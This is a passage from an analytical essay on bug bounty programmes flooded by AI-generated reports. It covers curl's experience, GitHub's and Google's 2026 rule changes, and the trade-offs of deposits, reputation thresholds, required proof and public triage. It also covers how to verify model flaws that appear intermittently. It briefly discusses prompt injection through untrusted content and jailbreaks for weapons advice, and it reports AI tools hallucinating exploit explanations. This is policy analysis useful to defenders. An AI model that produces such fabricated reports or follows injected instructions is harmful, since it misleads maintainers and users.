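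Ignoring the scanner would have been a mistake. In September Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, had used it to find a flaw that might let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl project rated the flaw high, its first such rating since 2023, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. The same scanner also found dozens of trivial flaws. Accuracy is a poor measure of a source's value when one of its reports can matter more than all the others.

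Splitting the findings into vulnerabilities and bugs also took more work than necessary, because the maintainers filed and assessed each of the 45 separately. If the scanner had ranked its findings by the estimated likelihood that each was a vulnerability, the maintainers could have started at the top and treated the rest as ordinary bugs.

### GitHub's and Google's restrictions in 2026

GitHub tightened its bug bounty rules twice. Earlier in the year, it began to require a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. It closes reports as "Not Applicable" if they fall in categories it has already ruled out, which can lower the reporter's reputation on HackerOne. It sends merchandise instead of money for minor findings that lead to a fix. It allows reporters to use AI as long as a person checks the result.

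GitHub cut its bug bounty payouts from 27 July. A critical flaw used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), and now earns $10,000 in the public programme. Low-severity findings earn $250. VIP members get three to four times as much at every severity level. Newcomers can send up to four reports before they must meet HackerOne's standard for accuracy.

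In terms of the submission rule, GitHub lowered *R* and raised both *c* and *L* within a few months. If junk reports fall, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. The lower payouts affect true and false reports alike, but the other two changes do little harm to a hunter who has a real flaw and a working demonstration.

GitHub's policy treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give an AI tool the content that contained it. It takes the same view of unexpected output from a language model that reads untrusted text. GitHub argues that the user decided to trust the content. But people use these tools partly to examine code they don't yet trust, so a truthful reporter may reasonably consider something a flaw that GitHub considers the user's mistake. GitHub says it still wants reports of attacks that get past a real security control.

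Google's restrictions began in March with its bounty for open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says that Google had seen a "massive surge" of AI-generated reports. Some contained hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run. Google asked for stronger proof and dropped some of its lower rewards. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes this as a ban on AI-generated reports, but in the statement it quotes, Google asks only for better evidence.

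These changes evidently weren't enough, since Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products on 1 October. The programme had paid from $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). It still accepts reports about the supply chain, the systems developers use to build and distribute the code. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

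Google said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid, in the same season that Stenberg said curl's junk reports were practically gone. Money may explain the difference, because Google paid for reports and curl did not. The difference may also be partly due to how each classifies reports. Google treats a real coding mistake with no effect on security as invalid, while Stenberg counts it as a useful bug report. Without a breakdown of Google's rejections, we can't tell how many reports described invented flaws and how many exaggerated real ones.

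In the meantime, Markovic notes, Google has pointed hunters towards a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code. Hunters are paid only if they contribute something that works. This suits people who can program, and it addresses one of Stenberg's complaints, that few reporters help to fix what they find. It would not work for model flaws, because an outsider can't retrain the model.

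### Whom each remedy shuts out

Four remedies come up repeatedly. Each also keeps out some people with true reports.

| Remedy | How it discourages bad reports | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, returned if the report is valid | Rejection costs money | People with little money or no means of international payment |
| Reputation threshold | Rejection costs future access | Newcomers, and people who find only one flaw |
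| Required proof | Unchecked claims take more work | Ordinary users, and finders of flaws that are hard to reproduce |
| Public triage | Anyone can see and challenge a bad claim | People who need privacy, and flaws too dangerous to publish |

A deposit applies the $5 penalty from the example directly. curl considered a similar entry fee and rejected it. Stenberg expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought a fee would deter some people with real findings. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article proposed that reporters pay $10 and get $20 back for a real bug. Only reporters who were more than 50% sure of acceptance would expect to gain from that, and curl was confirming about 15% of reports even in good years. A small deposit and a large reward would be much less discouraging. The company could also refund the deposit when its staff thought a report was an honest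 mistake, but they would then have to judge what the reporter believed.

Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne's claim that reputation thresholds and rate limits together cut invalid reports to around 25%. But thresholds can shut out newcomers, and most people who report flaws to curl have never reported one there before. With GitHub's four attempts, a newcomer whose reports are right 60% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting all four wrong. For someone who is right 15% of the time, the chance is 52%, and one of the reports that person never sends might have been important. Triagers already seem to favour reporters they know, and a threshold turns that preference into a rule. Thresholds also don't prevent bad reports from established reporters who stop checking their reports, as curl found in December 2023.

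Requiring proof used to deter false reports partly because proof took work to produce. Stenberg says that demonstrating a flaw now takes "just a prompt or two", so that work has mostly gone. Proof is still useful if the company can run it. The false report that curl received in May 2025 came with debugger output, which anyone can make up, whereas maintainers can run a program that is supposed to crash curl on their own machine and see whether it does. Stenberg also asks for a short first paragraph in the reporter's own words, because someone who can't explain the flaw briefly probably hasn't understood it. Writing that paragraph takes a few minutes, and the requirement excludes hardly anyone, except perhaps people who struggle to write in English.

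Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Anyone can comment on whether a reported flaw is real, how severe it is, and how to fix it. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, which is why high- and critical-severity ones stay private. Public triage is the only one of the four remedies that also restrains the recipient, because other people can see the report and object if curl wrongly dismisses a vulnerability. Public triage may also discourage theft and splitting, since the real finder or another reader could recognise the work.

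### Flaws that appear only some of the time

These remedies work differently for a model that misbehaves in one attempt out of ten, because a triager who tries five times has only a 41% chance of seeing the flaw. With a $5 deposit, the reporter would lose about $3 on average, which is small compared with an expected reward of $205. A reputation threshold is much harsher. If the programme required half of a hunter's reports to be judged valid, it would eventually exclude someone who specialised in such flaws and reported them all truthfully.

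Reporters should state how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and triagers should make enough new attempts to check the claimed success rate.

If a behaviour occurs in 10% of attempts, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it never appears, the company has some reason to doubt the claim, but it should repeat the test before imposing a penalty, because about one truthful report in twenty would fail by chance. The 50% rule in OpenAI's safety bounty avoids this work but excludes rarer flaws.

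The maintainers of curl can't see what happened on a reporter's computer, but an AI company that runs a model on its own servers often keeps a record of the conversations. If the reporter identified the relevant ones and let the company check them, it could see whether the model gave the reported answer and how often the same account had tried and failed to get it. This doesn't work if the company has deleted the records or the reporter used several accounts, and people who test models under an alias may not want anyone to read everything they typed. But reporters wouldn't need money, a track record or programming skills, so an ordinary user could meet the requirement as easily as a professional.

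The company would still have to judge whether an answer was harmful, and it would control the evidence. Public triage would help with both problems when a flaw is safe to publish, such as a tendency to give bad legal advice or favour one group of job applicants. Lawyers could comment on the advice, and volunteers could repeat the test. Ten people making 30 attempts each would together have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred attempts. They would have to record the model version and settings, or an update could make a true report look false. A jailbreak for weapons advice is too dangerous to test publicly, so the developer or a trusted outside body would have to make the 300 attempts.
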